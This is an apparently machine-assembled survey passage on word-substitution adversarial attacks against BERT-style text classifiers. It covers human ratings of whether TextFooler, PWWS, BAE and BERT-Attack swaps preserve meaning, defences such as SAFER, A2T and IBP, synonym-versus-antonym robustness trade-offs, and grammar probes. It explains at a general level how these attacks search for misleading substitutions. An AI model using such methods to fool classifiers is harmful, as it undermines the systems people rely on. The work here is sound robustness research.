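Crowd workers judged the substitutions one at a time, rating from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 substitutions shown with a few surrounding words. Every attack averaged below the midpoint of 4, with or without context. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions shown in context averaged above 5.

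PWWS's score fell the most when workers saw the context, from 3.83 to 2.70. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give a likely reason: PWWS pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses. For example, it may replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" with "urge", which is a synonym only when "recommend" means pushing for something. Of 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG's News articles, they found that 20.2% used a synonym for the original word's sense and 75.4% used one for a different sense. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had, so some of the mismatches may be the tool's errors.

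### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues needed a way to get from swaps to texts. They count an attacked text as valid only if every swap in it is valid, meaning that its average rating reaches a chosen threshold. If $v$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that replace exactly $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid text})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,v^{\,i}$$

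With $v=0.24$, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has about 1%. At a threshold of 5, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. These estimates, made without anyone rating the whole texts, are the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve semantics.

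The rule is very strict for texts with many changes. TextFooler replaced 24% of the words in AG's News training articles, which average 44 words, so it changed roughly ten words per article. If workers had accepted 80% of the swaps, only about 11% of texts with ten swaps would pass. The formula also treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think it therefore overestimates the share of valid texts, partly because readers probably become less forgiving as the number of changes grows. But if bad swaps cluster in certain texts, more texts are fully valid than the formula predicts. The ratings of single swaps are therefore stronger evidence than the 96% to 99% estimate, although even those ratings imply that most texts with several swaps contain at least one that readers reject.

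### Why the attack papers reported the opposite

The papers that introduced these attacks mostly concluded that the altered texts kept their original meaning. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label attacked versions of 100 film-review sentences and 100 SNLI examples, and mark each attacked sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its source. Jin and colleagues concluded that people classified the attacked texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Other evaluations were also small, with three participants each for BERT-Attack and BAE and six for PWWS, according to *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023).

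The wording of the question explains part of the gap. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collected ten answers per text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") they had set as the standard. Workers can misread even this question. In the first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence, so the researchers had to add a warning.

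People's judgments about whether a substitution preserves meaning also depend on what they are shown. Someone comparing two long reviews may overlook a changed word, but Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changes. A judge who only has to label a review can rely on the unchanged words, even if the new ones are odd.

By far the largest of these studies, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, asked about both label and meaning. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using three sets of film and service reviews, and showed the resulting texts to 378 people. Participants gave 71.86% of the attacked texts the original label, but they did so for only 88.78% of the unaltered texts. The substitutions therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

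The next table covers the four attacks that appear in both studies. The ratings of single swaps in context come from Hauser and colleagues, and the last two columns, which concern whole texts, come from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Average rating of a swap (1 to 7) | Swaps rated above 5 | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% |
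| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 1.7 | 55.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, which suggests that they disagree much less than it appears from their headline figures. An estimated 4% of TextFooler's texts preserve the meaning under the strict rule, but readers label its texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones (the difference is not statistically significant). The original label is therefore usually still right, and training on these texts should add few wrong examples. For BAE's texts, readers agree with the original label only slightly more often than chance, so a classifier trained to keep that label would often learn to ignore sentiment.

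BAE did poorly despite having the strictest sentence-similarity limit, which also shows how little such a limit achieves. BAE's masked language model suggests words that fit the context, and "dreadful" fits wherever "wonderful" does. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives sentences with antonyms nearly the same similarity scores as sentences with synonyms. The counter-fitted word vectors that TextFooler uses separate antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly, but they barely separate synonyms that match a word's sense in context from synonyms of its other senses. This could explain why TextFooler's swaps often read badly but seldom reverse the text's sentiment.

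Dyrmishi and colleagues used only sentiment tasks and texts of at most 50 words, so their figures may overstate the damage to labels in long IMDB reviews and understate it in SNLI. Their ratings also do not apply to substitutes from today's much larger language models, which can follow an instruction to keep the meaning. Papers on defences often assume that substitutions preserve meaning. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) still describes adversarial changes as "human-imperceptible", although Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants recognised 60% of the attacked texts as computer-altered.

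### Attack success under stricter limits

If attacks succeed largely by using bad substitutes, requiring better ones should lower their success rate. To test this, Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which raters agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word similarity minimum accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone brought the success rate back to 87.1% on IMDB and 74.6% on Yelp.

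Hauser and colleagues object that a word limit of 0.9 also excludes many swaps that people accept. They made a smaller correction. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so a series of small steps can take it far from the original. When they compared every version with the original and left the limits unchanged, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. BERT is clearly less fragile than the published attack rates imply, but half of the Yelp reviews still had a successful attack, which sits badly with the title *BERT is Robust!*

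Their defence has two steps. During training, it replaces up to 40% of the words in each text, starting with those that most affect the loss. The replacements are chosen at random from words with a similarity above 0.5, with less similar words favoured because the attacks tend to use them. At test time, the defence makes eight randomly reworded versions of the input and adds up their scores, much as SAFER does. On AG's News, training alone lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and adding the second step lowered it to 3.9%. On Yelp, the rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% and then to 4.4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than one point.

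The success rates below 5% depend on conditions that favour the defence. Hauser and colleagues first added a limit on word similarity to PWWS and BERT-Attack, and this limit alone cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG's News from 79.4% to 20.7%. They also ran the attacks against the classifier without the rewording step, which they applied only to the finished texts. An attack run against the whole system might do better, as TextFooler did when it ran a new search against the A2T-trained model.

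The training step is also ironic, because it keeps the original label on texts full of the kind of substitutes that the workers had rejected. Hauser and colleagues concede that such texts may not be valid inputs, but argue that they are necessary because the attacks have so much freedom in how they replace words.

Morris and colleagues compared training on better and worse substitutions more directly. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 attacked texts and the stricter version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding the stricter version's texts slightly raised it. Wrong labels could explain this difference, but TextFooler's set was also about nine times larger. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

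### Rare words and rare word pairs

Attacks also tend to choose words that the classifier has seldom seen. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues found that the median word replaced by TextFooler occurred 4,240 times in the training data, while the median substitute occurred 19 times. The substitutes were also less typical of the correct class. In AG's News, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced had their highest relative frequency in articles with the correct label, compared with 25% of the substitutes, which is about the rate expected by chance with four labels.

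Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the count to sequences of words. For each text, they averaged how often its single words, or its sequences of two or more words, occur in the training data. Across six attacks, three types of classifier and two datasets, this average fell in 91.3% of the attacked texts for single words and in 93.5% for pairs. Counting pairs can detect substitutions that counting single words misses. When an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by", the new word was more common (22 occurrences against 6), but neither of the pairs it formed with its neighbours appeared in the training data.

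We should expect a high percentage even without any preference for rarity, because most synonyms of a common word are less common. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people who wrote adversarial substitutions by hand also chose rarer words, in both failed and successful attempts, though by a smaller margin than the automated attacks. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence from random swaps, finding that ordinary classifiers did worse on texts where the swaps lowered word frequency than on texts where they raised it. The detector in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) works in reverse, replacing rare words with common ones of similar meaning to judge whether someone has tampered with a text.

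Lu and colleagues then used rarity to train classifiers. They started from a method like ASCC, which uses gradients to find the most damaging mixture of synonym vectors. Their version shifts the mixture towards synonyms that form rare word pairs instead of using gradients. Averaged over three classifiers and three attacks, accuracy under attack on IMDB was 10.7% with normal training, 68.2% with the gradient method and 69.3% with theirs. On AG's News, the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. The gradient method also trained the classifier more on rare sequences.

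These results favour the learned-substitutions explanation. Exposing a classifier to unfamiliar synonyms from a list, without searching for its mistakes, gives about the same robustness as searching for the worst case. Much of the benefit may therefore consist of learning that "wondrous" can replace "wonderful". Learning this adds a little knowledge about words, which partly supports the better-understanding explanation, but it doesn't require a better grasp of how words combine.

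Rare words do not explain every attack's success. BERT-Attack's substitutes on Yelp occurred a median of 3,398 times in the training data, not far below the 4,521 for the words they replaced, yet the attack succeeded on 93% of reviews. Hauser and colleagues suspect that its loose limits allowed substitutes that were more effective than rare synonyms. Judging by workers' ratings of its swaps, many of those substitutes probably changed BERT's prediction by changing the review's meaning.

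## Behaviour on meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits

Swapping words for their antonyms is the most direct way to test whether robust training improves a classifier's understanding or only makes it less sensitive to edits, but few researchers have tried this on normally and robustly trained versions of the same classifier. The main study appeared in 2022 and covers BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. A smaller experiment by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used networks thousands of times smaller than BERT. The results should be compared with a normally trained baseline, because ordinary training already leaves language models quite under-sensitive to changes in meaning.

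### Under-sensitivity after ordinary training

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested two systems that write replies in technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They negated the first verb of each message or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall". They compared the technical verbs and nouns in each system's reply with those in the reply a person had written to the unedited messages. A system that took the edit into account should have matched that reply less closely and scored lower.

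Negation and antonym swaps did not significantly change either system's scores. VHRED, one of the two, scored 5.94 for technical verbs on the original chats, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonym swaps. Machine-written paraphrases, which should have made no difference, cut its score to 4.25. VHRED was therefore too sensitive to rewording and not sensitive enough to negation.

Niu and Bansal conclude that the models ignored the changes in meaning, which is slightly too strong. On their similarity measure, VHRED's replies did change after negation, about as much as after swaps of neighbouring words. But the technical content of the replies matched the old answer as well as before.

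Both classifiers and question-answering models can fail to change their output when an edit changes the meaning of the input. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) attacked a large version of BERT that answers questions about Wikipedia passages and can reply that a passage holds no answer. Asked for the new name of Fort Caroline, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Asked instead for the new name of Robert Oppenheimer, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

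Welbl and colleagues' attack program looks for a name swap that makes the model more confident in its original answer. It found one for 54.7% of the questions to which BERT had given an answer. RoBERTa, which has the same design but better pre-training, was vulnerable on 34.5%. Swapping ordinary words for others of the same part of speech succeeded against BERT on up to 95% of questions, but many of those swaps were poor. When the researchers inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind, 84% of the name swaps but only 51% of the word swaps had produced a proper question with a different answer or none. Most of the other word swaps produced nonsense or bad grammar, and 15% left the correct answer unchanged. Edits meant to change the label can therefore be as unreliable as edits meant to preserve it.

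### Synonym and antonym attacks on the same classifiers

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both kinds of error in normally and robustly trained classifiers. They chose sentence-pair tasks, where replacing one word with its opposite is likely to break the relation between the sentences. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They also ran BERT on SNLI, which resembles MNLI, and on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases.

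Chen and colleagues did robust training with SAFER, the method based on random synonym swaps, for 15 passes through the data and attacked the classifier after each pass. The synonym attack used TextFooler's search and could replace any number of words, choosing from each word's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The antonym attack could replace only one word, in either sentence, with an antonym from WordNet, and it succeeded if the classifier kept its old prediction. They left out pairs labelled neutral in MNLI and pairs of different questions in QQP, because an antonym rarely changes those labels.

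The next table gives the attack success rates. They are averages over three training runs, except for the A2T figures, which have no reported spread.

| Task and model | Synonym attack: normal | Synonym attack: A2T | Synonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: normal | Antonym attack: A2T | Antonym attack: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
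| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% | – | 3.2% | 67.8% | – | 77.2% |
| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% | – | 4.2% | 69.9% | – | 72.1% |

SAFER made every classifier more robust to synonyms and more under-sensitive to antonyms. On MNLI, antonym success rose by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa, well above the standard deviations between SAFER runs (1.6 and 2.2 points). On a second MNLI test set, with texts from other sources, it rose by 7 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa. The MRPC result is less certain because the standard deviation between SAFER runs was 4.3 points.

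Accuracy on unaltered pairs showed little sign of this. Compared with normal training, SAFER changed that accuracy by no more than a point in five of the six rows and lowered it by 1.6 points for RoBERTa on MNLI.

These results count against the better-understanding explanation for SAFER, because a classifier that understood meaning better should react to antonyms at least as often as before. But the loss of sensitivity is far from uniform. On MNLI, SAFER cut BERT's failures on synonyms by more than two thirds, while the share of pairs on which BERT reacted to every antonym swap the attack tried fell only from 42.5% to 36.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two attacks differ in how many words they may change, but a classifier that had simply become less sensitive to all word changes would probably have lost much more of its response to antonyms.

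Results for A2T, which trains on substitutions chosen by an attack, do not fit this pattern. Antonym success fell by 1 point for BERT on MNLI and by almost 9 on QQP, but rose by 1 and 2 points for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues' figures clearly show greater vulnerability to antonyms only for SAFER, although they write that both methods increase it. Without a spread for A2T, differences of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

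A2T may be a milder form of training than SAFER. It trains on the original texts as well as the attacked ones, and it reduced the success of synonym attacks by only about half as much. That could explain why antonym attacks did not succeed more often, but not why they succeeded less often on QQP. Training on synonyms therefore does not automatically produce the trade-off, and the choice of substitutes or the amount of training on them seems to matter.

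The batch-size experiment also suggests that the amount of training on synonym substitutions matters. Classifiers trained with SAFER in smaller batches became more robust to synonyms but more vulnerable to antonyms, on both MNLI and QQP. They also did worse on unaltered pairs. Chen and colleagues think these models overfitted to the synonym examples. Smaller batches also mean more weight updates in each pass through the data, so these classifiers were in effect trained more to ignore substitutions.

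Chen and colleagues tested negation by adding "not" to a verb or removing it, for example changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", and repeated the comparison as SAFER training progressed. On QQP, negation attacks became more successful as synonym attacks became less so. On MNLI, they found no significant trade-off. If SAFER reduced responses to every kind of edit, negation attacks should have become more successful on both tasks. Because SAFER swaps one word for another, it should not teach a classifier to ignore an added "not". The MNLI result therefore fits the learned-substitutions explanation better, while the QQP result fits reduced sensitivity.

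### Weaknesses of the antonym comparison

Chen and colleagues built the attack's synonym lists the same way as the lists used in SAFER's training. The fall to 10.6% on MNLI therefore measures robustness to the kind of swaps the classifier was trained on, and an attack using other candidate words would probably succeed more often.

SAFER's word lists could also have caused part of the rise in antonym success. Chen and colleagues describe their word vectors only as GloVe and do not mention counter-fitting, so the lists may have included antonyms. If so, the classifier would have learned in training to ignore those particular swaps, and that part of the rise would not reflect a general loss of sensitivity. Counting the WordNet antonyms in the lists would show whether this happened, but the paper does not report a count.

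The labels are uncertain too. Chen and colleagues assume that an antonym changes the correct label, but concede that it sometimes doesn't. In an invented MNLI pair, "A tall man is running in the park" entails "A man is outdoors". The entailment still holds if "tall" is replaced with "short", so a perfect classifier would keep its prediction and the attack would count as a success. The attack also searches for swaps that leave the prediction unchanged, which favours harmless ones like this.

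The same pairs and antonyms were used to test both training methods, so bad labels inflate both rates. Bad labels could explain the rise only if SAFER had made classifiers better at ignoring words that really are irrelevant. Without human labels for the edited pairs, nobody can rule this out. QQP provides more reliable evidence, because replacing a word with its antonym in just one of two equivalent questions usually makes them different. Antonym success on QQP rose by 5 or 6 points for both models.

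The normally trained models already kept their prediction for at least one antonym swap in more than half of the MNLI pairs. Under-sensitivity on this test therefore comes mostly from ordinary training, and SAFER adds to it. Chen and colleagues also tried to include toxic comment detection, but they dropped the task because inserting toxic words fooled the available models almost every time, so the failure rate could hardly rise further. Their results are limited to sentence pairs and don't directly cover sentiment or topic classification, where most robust training takes place.

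### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether certified training with IBP helps or harms a sentiment classifier's handling of negation, mixed sentiment ("Despite X acted well, this movie is boring") and sarcasm. They trained networks on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They generated one test set from their own templates, which had slots for names, genres and adjectives. The other consisted of real sentences that Barnes and colleagues had collected from several datasets in 2019.

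La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 networks of each kind, which had about 40,000 parameters and took inputs of at most 25 words. The next table gives average accuracy; guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test. The IBP columns list the result for a radius of 0.001 first and then for 0.01.

| Construction and network | Templates: normal | Templates: IBP | Real sentences: normal | Real sentences: IBP |
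|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40% | 39%, 42% | 63% | 65%, 61% |
| Negation, CNN | 38% | 50%, 47% | 46% | 51%, 43% |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47% | 29%, 28% | 70% | 72%, 71% |
| Mixed sentiment, CNN | 48% | 54%, 45% | 55% | 46%, 55% |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51% | 43%, 44% | 71% | 56%, 52% |
| Sarcasm, CNN | 48% | 64%, 17% | 31% | 58%, 16% |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska summarise the IBP networks as comparable to the normal ones or worse. That is fair on average, but individual results vary. On template negation, IBP improved the CNN by about 10 points, a significant gain. On mixed sentiment, IBP lowered the fully connected network's score by 18 points or more on the templates but not at all on the real sentences. This discrepancy suggests that some of the differences reflect the wording of the templates and have little to do with how the network handles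 mixed opinions.

Several of the average scores are nearly meaningless because the results vary so much between networks. The CNN's 64% on sarcastic templates has a standard deviation of 40 points, so some of the 20 networks must have got almost everything right and others almost everything wrong. The sample templates for sarcasm all have a negative label. If the whole set does, a network can score near 100% or near 0% by favouring one label, without recognising sarcasm. Template labels can also be doubtful. For example, "This comedy movie is not extremely boring" would count as a positive review.

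IBP had little chance to help or hurt in this test. A radius of 0.01 is about 0.3% of the width of the space the word vectors occupy, so the box around a word probably contains no other word. Jia and colleagues' version of IBP covers whole lists of synonyms, which is a far stricter requirement for the classifier.

The networks also barely handled negation to begin with. Their accuracy on negated templates was below 50%, which suggests that they reacted to "bad" and ignored the "not" before it. In a separate experiment, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added many copies of negated sentences to the training data. Accuracy on the templates rose from 48% to 64% for an LSTM and from 48% to 60% for a self-attention network, but barely changed for the fully connected networks and CNNs, the two designs in the IBP comparison.

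An ordinary BERT scored 79% on the negation templates and 86% on the real negated sentences, although its 90% accuracy on SST-2 was no better than that of the small networks. These scores come from a single model, since fine-tuning 20 would have taken too much compute, but the gap between BERT and the small networks is much larger than any effect of IBP on negation. A deep LSTM without BERT's pre-training scored only 58%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pre-training matters more here than depth or attention. IBP might still damage BERT's ability to handle negation, but they did not train BERT with it.

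### Training on meaning-changing edits

Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of edit, a method they call balanced adversarial training. For each text, they generated one version with random synonyms and one with an antonym. They then added a loss term that pulls the synonym version's representation towards the original's and pushes the antonym version's away.

With the better of two variants, the success rate of antonym attacks against BERT on MNLI fell from 57.5% to about 34%, and that of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 25.7%. On QQP, the antonym rate fell from 44.9% to 16.2% and the synonym rate from 21.2% to 15.7%. RoBERTa improved by similar amounts against antonym attacks but by only 2 or 3 points against synonym attacks. BERT's accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed within half a point of its accuracy under normal training on all but one of these tasks, where it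 rose by slightly more. Batch size made little difference this time.

BERT-sized models can therefore become both more robust to synonyms and more responsive to antonyms, although SAFER's results alone might have suggested otherwise. However, synonym attacks succeed two to four times as often against the balanced models as against SAFER. Giving synonyms more weight in the loss also made antonym attacks succeed more often, so the two aims still conflict to some extent. The comparison with SAFER is slightly imperfect because the balanced models trained for two or three passes through the data, while SAFER trained for 15.

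Chen and colleagues took the antonyms for both training and the attack from the same WordNet lists. The model may therefore have only memorised which words are opposites, so the learned-substitutions explanation applies to this defence as much as to any synonym defence.

Niu and Bansal had used a similar idea for dialogue. Let $t$ be the human reply, $s$ the original messages and $a$ the messages after negation or an antonym swap. Their extra penalty is

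$$\max\big(0,\;M+\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid s)\big)$$

With a margin $M$ of 0.1, the penalty falls to zero once the old reply is sufficiently less likely after the edited messages than after the original ones. Training with it lowered VHRED's verb score on negated chats from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended, without hurting its score on ordinary chats. But the penalty only makes the old reply less likely, so a lower score does not show that the new reply makes sense. Niu and Bansal also trained their systems on paraphrases and typing errors, but they did not test those systems on negated chats. That test would have shown a trade-off four years before Chen and colleagues looked for one.

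Reading comprehension offers better evidence that models can learn more than the specific edits in their training data. Welbl and colleagues added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data and marked them as unanswerable. The success rate of their attack fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. When they repeated the attack with names that had not appeared in the training swaps, it succeeded on 20.7% of questions, against 51.7% for the ordinary model, so the retrained model had evidently learned more than a list of names.

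Training with swapped names also improved scores on two different tests. One measures over-sensitivity by adding a distracting sentence to the passage without changing the answer. The model's score on it rose from 66.0 to 70.3. The other uses a smaller BERT trained on passages that contain only one number, date or person, so that it can answer "How many ...?" by picking the only number, and then tests it on passages that contain several. The score on number questions rose from 48.0 to 58.9, presumably because training with swapped names made the model take more of the question into account.

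These gains are the best support in this group of studies for a form of the better-understanding explanation, but the training used meaning-changing edits and no synonyms. The model's score on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0 to 80.7, but its score on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2, so part of its robustness comes from answering less often.

Certified training can target under-sensitivity too. In *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) used IBP to enforce the rule that a classifier must not become more confident when words are deleted from the first sentence of an SNLI pair. An ordinary attention-based network often broke this rule. They could delete at least 78% of that sentence's words in a fifth of the test pairs without lowering the network's confidence.

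With IBP training, the share of pairs that the network classified correctly while provably obeying the rule rose from 2.8% to 18.4%, and accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 77.2% to 75.5%. On MNLI, the same share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%. The effect of IBP depends on the rule that training enforces, so IBP does not inherently make a network ignore its input.

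However, a classifier that gives the same output for every text satisfies this rule, because its confidence never rises after a deletion. SNLI has three labels of roughly equal frequency, so this classifier would be correct and provably satisfy the rule on about a third of the pairs, more than the IBP-trained network. A guarantee against rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the words it should.

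Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, tested whether training on label-changing edits protects a classifier against attacks that preserve the label. They trained BERT on six datasets, using only 10 original texts per class expanded with automatic edits, and then ran TextFooler and two attacks that mainly introduce typing errors. They counted 12 configurations in which robustness improved over plain training, 11 of which involved label-changing edits. On AG's News, for example, TextFooler's success rate fell from 69% to 60% with label-changing edits and to 66% with label-preserving ones.

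The method with the most consistent gains shuffles together the sentences of two texts with different labels and gives the mixture a share of each label. This is very different from a small edit that reverses the meaning, so the result provides little evidence about antonyms. Each figure also comes from the best of several variants, tested on 100 texts per attack.

The pattern did not hold for sentiment. Label-changing edits raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 48% to 61%, and label-preserving edits raised it to 64%. On IMDB they lowered TextFooler's rate from 86% to 56% but raised that of one typing-error attack from 25% to 32%. Most of the augmented sentiment models were more accurate than the plain ones on unaltered reviews, but they were not reliably harder to attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave the cause open.

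## Probes for grammar and word order in adversarially trained models

"It is good, not bad" and "It is bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. A classifier that only adds up evidence word by word can't tell them apart, so keeping track of grammar and word order would be one sign of better understanding. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, tested for this in BERT after normal training and after embedding-based adversarial training, which shifts word vectors instead of swapping words. Their study is the most detailed comparison of its kind, and its results are quite favourable to adversarial training, though they provide little evidence about robustness to synonyms.

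### Two kinds of grammar test

A trained probe is a small classifier that takes a model's representation as input. Researchers freeze the model, run sentences through it, and save the vectors from one layer. They train the probe to predict a property of each sentence or word, such as the tense of the main verb, from these vectors, and measure its accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy means the information is readable at that layer. The probe is usually simple, often linear, so that it has little capacity to compute the property itself.

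A harder task for a probe is dependency parsing, in which every word except one attaches to another word, called its head. In "The critic praised the clever film", for example, "clever" attaches to "film" and "film" to "praised". The probe's score is the percentage of words whose heads it identifies correctly.

Minimal-pair tests need no extra training. Each pair contains two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "A teacher wasn't insulted by Julie" and "A teacher wasn't died by Julie". The researcher hides the word that differs and checks whether BERT's word-prediction layer gives "insulted" a higher score than "died". Random guessing would be right half the time.

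### Sensitivity to word order

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks: DBpedia (encyclopedia entries sorted by type), SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences), AG's News and MR (short film reviews). Their main adversarial method took 20 gradient steps to find each harmful shift, and a weaker version took one.

They then randomly shuffled the words of each validation text ten times and averaged the accuracy. The next table gives the results for normal training and the 20-step method.

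| Dataset | Original order: normal | Original order: adversarial | Shuffled: normal | Shuffled: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| SUBJ | 96.8% | 96.5% | 81.2% | 72.6% |
| AG's News | 94.3% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| MR | 87.1% | 86.9% | 71.3% | 68.6% |

A lower score on shuffled text is better here because it means the classifier was using word order. On SUBJ, shuffling lowered the normal model's score by 16 points and the adversarial model's by 24. The gap was much smaller on the other datasets, at 0.6 to 2.6 points. The 20-step models scored lower on shuffled text than the one-step models on all four datasets, so the effect seems to grow as the training gets stronger. However, the one-step model for MR did slightly better on shuffled reviews than the normal model.

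These results count against the reduced-sensitivity explanation, at least for this method, because that explanation predicts that shuffling would affect the adversarially trained models less. They are weaker evidence for better understanding, because nobody checked how many shuffled texts still had a recognisable label, and for those texts the prediction should have stayed the same. Shuffling is also a drastic change, so a model could respond strongly to it and still fail to respond when a single word is replaced with its antonym.

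### How much grammar survives fine-tuning

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran minimal-pair tests from Marvin and Linzen (2018) and BLiMP (2020). They also trained linear probes on the last layer. The table below shows selected results, with the normal model first in each cell and the adversarial model second. Anaphora agreement means that a word such as "himself" or "themselves" matches the noun it refers to. Island effects are limits on which part of a sentence a question can ask about.

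| Test | BERT before fine-tuning | DBpedia | SUBJ | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (Marvin and Linzen) | 91.0 | 88.7, 89.4 | 90.7, 90.1 | 90.6, 91.7 | 78.2, 88.3 |
| Anaphora agreement (Marvin and Linzen) | 95.3 | 95.1, 93.5 | 73.7, 89.4 | 65.0, 90.7 | 69.5, 90.0 |
| Anaphora agreement (BLiMP) | 97.2 | 98.2, 98.3 | 88.9, 96.1 | 95.0, 98.1 | 89.9, 95.5 |
| Island effects (BLiMP) | 76.4 | 77.4, 75.1 | 84.4, 84.0 | 78.8, 85.6 | 76.0, 81.6 |
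| Part of speech (linear probe) | 94.7 | 93.6, 93.9 | 92.7, 93.3 | 91.7, 93.1 | 90.9, 93.3 |
| Parsing (linear probe) | 79.3 | 74.9, 76.4 | 72.7, 74.8 | 69.7, 74.0 | 66.6, 74.2 |

Across the study's eight minimal-pair tests, the adversarial model won 22 of 24 comparisons on SUBJ, AG's News and MR, but only four of eight on DBpedia. It won every comparison that used a linear probe.

Most of this advantage comes from preserving more of the grammar that BERT learned in pre-training, and adversarial training adds little to that grammar. On MR, normal fine-tuning lowered the parsing score by 12.7 points from BERT's original 79.3, while adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 5.1. The adversarial models beat the original BERT on some minimal-pair tests, but by no more than 1.2 points except on island effects. On those, the model trained normally on SUBJ improved as much as the adversarial one, so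 the gain must come from fine-tuning on SUBJ.

This would also explain the weak results on DBpedia. Normal fine-tuning on that dataset left anaphora agreement almost unchanged at 95.1%, so adversarial training had little damage to prevent.

The largest gap in the table is about 26 percentage points, on anaphora agreement after training on AG's News. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this advantage as up to 38%, which is a relative gain. The same two models scored 95.0% and 98.1% on BLiMP's test of the same rule, so the normal model had not lost the agreement rule for "himself", although it failed on many of Marvin and Linzen's sentences.

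Part of the drop may also come from the test itself, which uses a word-prediction layer trained on BERT's original vectors. Training a classifier doesn't require the vectors to stay compatible with that layer, so a fine-tuned model can score badly even if its vectors still contain the grammatical information. In a related test, Ebrahimi and colleagues hid one word at a time and measured how far each model's predictions for it differed from the original BERT's. The 20-step models' predictions stayed closer to the original on all four datasets, which would help them on any test that relies on this layer.

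Linear probes avoid this problem because researchers train a new one for each model, and the gaps between models are smaller with these probes. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a series of more complex probes to check that the parsing result did not depend on the probe's simplicity. The adversarial model did better than the normal one at every level of complexity, and the original BERT did better than both.

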